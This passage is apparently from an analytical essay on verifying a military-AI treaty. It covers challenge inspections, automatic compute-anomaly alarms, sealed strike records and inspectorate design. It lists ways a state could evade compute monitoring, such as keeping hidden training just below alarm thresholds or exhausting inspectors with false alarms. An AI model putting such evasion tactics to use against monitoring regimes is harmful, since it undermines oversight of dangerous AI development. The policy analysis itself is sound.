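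This matters for autonomous weapons because states will want them most in wartime. A notice period also protects less against software than against mines. A state that has stopped making mines needs time to restart production, whereas B could legally write and test much of its autonomous software during the notice period and load it onto 200 drones the day the period ends. To make notice useful, a treaty would have to keep some physical limit in place until the period ends, such as a cap on the number of drones.

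### Why no state has used a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a strong procedure for suspected cheating. Any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) judge the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope.

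The accused state can, however, delay and restrict the search. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them inside the site, though they can watch the exits before then. It can also negotiate over what they see, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers.

By 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had used its right to request a challenge inspection, even against Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the gas attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of launching air strikes. It also questions the choice of one target. An inspection could have tested the intelligence about that site before the strike. But inspectors would have depended on Syrian and Russian forces for safe passage, and Syria could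 have cleaned a laboratory in the 108 hours allowed for granting access.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections have not been used because states do not invoke them when a violator has a powerful patron. This explanation is incomplete, because Russia could not have blocked an inspection of Syria without the votes of 30 other members of the OPCW Executive Council. Russia's protection mattered more after an inspection, when it could veto any Security Council response to the findings.

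An accuser also takes risks. By naming a building, it may reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. The accused may also retaliate by asking to inspect one of the accuser's military sites. States had less reason to take these risks because they could ask for consultations or a fact-finding mission instead.

The IAEA makes visits to suspect sites less confrontational. According to Baker, national intelligence agencies give it tips, which its staff combine with their own information to choose a site. Such visits are much more frequent in countries that have accepted an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, because they are politically easier to arrange there. A treaty on military AI could copy this by including a few visits to undeclared sites in the routine schedule, so that a visit would not be an accusation.

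### Could an alarm send the inspectors?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an anomaly in computing data should automatically trigger a challenge inspection, even if no government is willing to ask for one. They leave the calibration of these triggers to future work.

The difficulty is that an innocent site can also set off the alarm. Suppose B has 100 declared data centres, and each has a false alarm on one day in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and they are generous compared with the monitors that researchers have tested on single chips. B would still face

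100 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 37

unnecessary inspections a year. If B secretly broke the rules once a year and the alarm always caught it, 37 of every 38 inspections would find nothing. B could fairly complain of harassment, and inspectors might stop taking the alarms seriously.

The treaty could require two different alarms on the same day before an inspection, for example from a power meter and a network recorder. If their errors were independent, false alarms would lead to an inspection of B about once in 27 years. But if each alarm caught 90 percent of violations, the pair would catch only 81 percent. A single power failure could also set off both alarms.

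States could also manipulate the triggers:

- A could tamper with a sensor or rent B's computers and run a suspicious job on them, in order to get inspectors into a building it wanted to know more about.
- B could set off alarms on purpose at harmless sites, to exhaust the inspectors or use up an annual quota before starting a forbidden run.
- B could learn what sets off the alarm and keep its hidden work just below that level.

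An alarm should therefore lead first to a step less intrusive than a visit, such as automatically obliging B to preserve its records and explain the anomaly within a day. Inspectors would follow if B missed the deadline or if a rerun of the work failed to support its explanation. The governing body could still stop a visit by a large majority, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This would keep the proposal's main advantage, since inspectors would go unless many states objected, and no single government would have to make the accusation.

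Automatic triggers would shift the political argument to where the thresholds should be set, and a party could still refuse to let inspectors in. The triggers also suit data centres much better than weapons, because no network of sensors monitors whether a person ordered each drone strike.

### An attack without an order

Suppose A and B had promised that a person would order every strike. One of B's drones then hits a fuel depot in A, and A recovers a computer with targeting software from the wreckage.

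A sends its evidence to B and the treaty body and asks for clarification. B replies that an operator ordered the strike. The treaty body then requests the sealed record and compares its hash with the one inspectors hold. If the record is genuine and shows an order, A's case becomes much weaker. If it shows no order, the treaty body can find a violation. B might instead say it has lost the record.

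The treaty should make a missing record a violation in itself. The treaty body could then find B in breach of its duty to keep records without proving what happened inside the drone, much as the United States found Russia in breach for refusing inspections. But B will lose some records innocently, so one missing file should lead to closer checking, and a long series of them should lead to a finding of breach.

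The response should also depend on whether the attack was an accident or a policy. After a single software failure, B could ground that type of drone, pay compensation and show the treaty body how it fixed the fault. If the breaches continued, the body could examine a larger sample of B's records. It could then suspend B's vote, and other parties could stop selling B drone parts.

Retaliating in kind would be harder to justify. A might want to let its own drones attack without orders until B complied, but international law does not allow countermeasures that affect humanitarian protections. States are discussing human control under the CCW partly as a way to protect civilians, so A might remain bound even while B cheated. A treaty that presented human control purely as a limit on arms would give A more freedom to respond but would protect civilians less.

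### An undeclared training run

A training run leaves less time for this sequence. Suppose B secretly uses 10,000 chips for a 29-day run of 10^25 FLOP, and A notices on day 12.

If A followed the timetable of the Chemical Weapons Convention, B could take ten days to answer. If the Council's decision and the inspectors' journey together took one more day, and getting inside took the full 108 hours, inspectors could begin on day 27. Scher and colleagues propose shorter deadlines. B would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours, answer within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them. If that decision took two days, inspectors could enter on day 20.

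Even on day 20, B would have a partly trained model and could copy the latest snapshot and continue training at another site. An order to freeze the work while the two sides talk would therefore be more useful than a faster visit. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a technical body could pause declared runs that show worrying capabilities, but it would have to learn of a secret run before it could act.

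Daley wants evidence to arrive during training because a monitoring system that detects a run only after a party has finished and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He calls for continuous attestation, a rapid challenge procedure and agreement in advance on what counts as a significant breach.

### Why late detection is worth less for a model than for a missile

If inspectors discover B's hidden missile a year late, B can still destroy it while they watch. The missile is a single object, and B needs a factory and several months to replace it. B may already have used it to threaten A, but the violation is still reversible.

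A finished model is a file. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, B could copy it in

(8 × 10^12 bits) / (10^10 bits per second) = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. B could also carry it out of the building on a disk. If the treaty body then ordered B to delete the model, inspectors could watch B erase one copy but could not establish that no others existed. Closing the data centre would prevent another run there without undoing this one.

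Late detection still has some value. A large model needs many chips to serve thousands of analysts, so A could demand that B give up chips or accept monitors on the ones it keeps. The treaty could also let A train a model of the same size, which would reduce B's advantage but create a second dangerous model. B's model would become outdated within a year or two if its rivals kept improving theirs.

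None of this works well for the small model in a drone. B could copy it to all 200 drones in an evening and run it on computers they already carry. If A found out late, its remaining leverage would be over the drones themselves.

The INF case is a reason not to overstate the contrast, because a state may refuse for political reasons to reverse a violation even when it physically could. Russia could have destroyed its 9M729 missiles at any time after 2014 but chose to keep them.

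### What an AI inspectorate might look like

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation with three layers. The first is a global network that would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and any readings operators volunteered. The second is a team of inspectors who would routinely visit the most important facilities and follow up on anomalies and requests from governments. The third is the automatic right to a challenge inspection. The organisation would resemble the OPCW in its dealings with industry and the nuclear test-ban network in its reliance on remote monitoring.

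In a narrow treaty on military AI, the network would be useful mainly for large models, and armed forces are unlikely to volunteer readings from classified computers. Inspectors verifying human control would need other methods, such as visiting control stations and checking sealed records.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a complete agreement, but with a far broader aim. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they think could lead to human extinction. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, restrict research on better algorithms and put almost all AI chips under monitoring, for decades if necessary. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. A narrower treaty could still borrow the draft's procedures without the ban.

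| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues' draft | Andersson Sundén and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a challenge inspection? | Any party | Any party can ask | An automatic alarm |
| Who can stop it? | Three-quarters of the Council | Any member of the Council | Left open |
| Penalties | Loss of rights, collective measures, referral to the UN | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force | Left open |
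| Notice to leave | 90 days | 12 months, and the state gives up its chip clusters | Left open |

In the draft, challenge inspections require consensus approval from an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The chemical convention avoids this by letting a requested inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having the two powers run their own verification and receive all the technical body's information, but neither could inspect a building if the other refused access.

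The draft sets a lower procedural bar for using force. If a party has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, it may sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. One state could therefore attack a data centre in another without a vote, even though it would need the other state's consent to inspect the building. Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against such a threat anyway, and that explicit rules would deter violations and limit abuse. Even if force is justified against a threat of extinction, it would be far out of proportion to an undeclared run that produced a better logistics model, and a false alarm could start a war.

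Responses to narrower violations could escalate in smaller steps. Daley suggests enhancing inspections or suspending reciprocal market access. A treaty could start with extra visits, then reduce the number of chips B may run without monitors, and use trade sanctions only if B refused to cooperate. Each penalty should have a stated condition for ending it, though Syria's case shows that such conditions can be difficult to keep to.

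Great powers would probably not join a treaty that let others punish them by majority vote. A workable compromise might be to let them veto sanctions against themselves or their allies, but not block inspections or stop investigators from making and publishing findings. The OPCW's members achieved roughly this in 2018, over Russian opposition.

The organisation would also have to recruit people who understand the technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. Many tasks, such as counting chips and checking seals, would not need senior engineers, so a small group of specialists could support a larger staff of ordinary inspectors.

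Keeping the specialists may be harder than hiring them. OPCW staff have to leave after seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this limit for a loss of expertise and advise a new body not to copy it. Companies could lend engineers instead, but those engineers might have to inspect their own employer or a competitor. Scher and colleagues' draft would require both the accuser and the accused to approve the members of a challenge team. This would help with conflicts of interest, but it would also let the accused reject the engineers most likely to find a violation, unless the two sides had agreed on a list of names beforehand.
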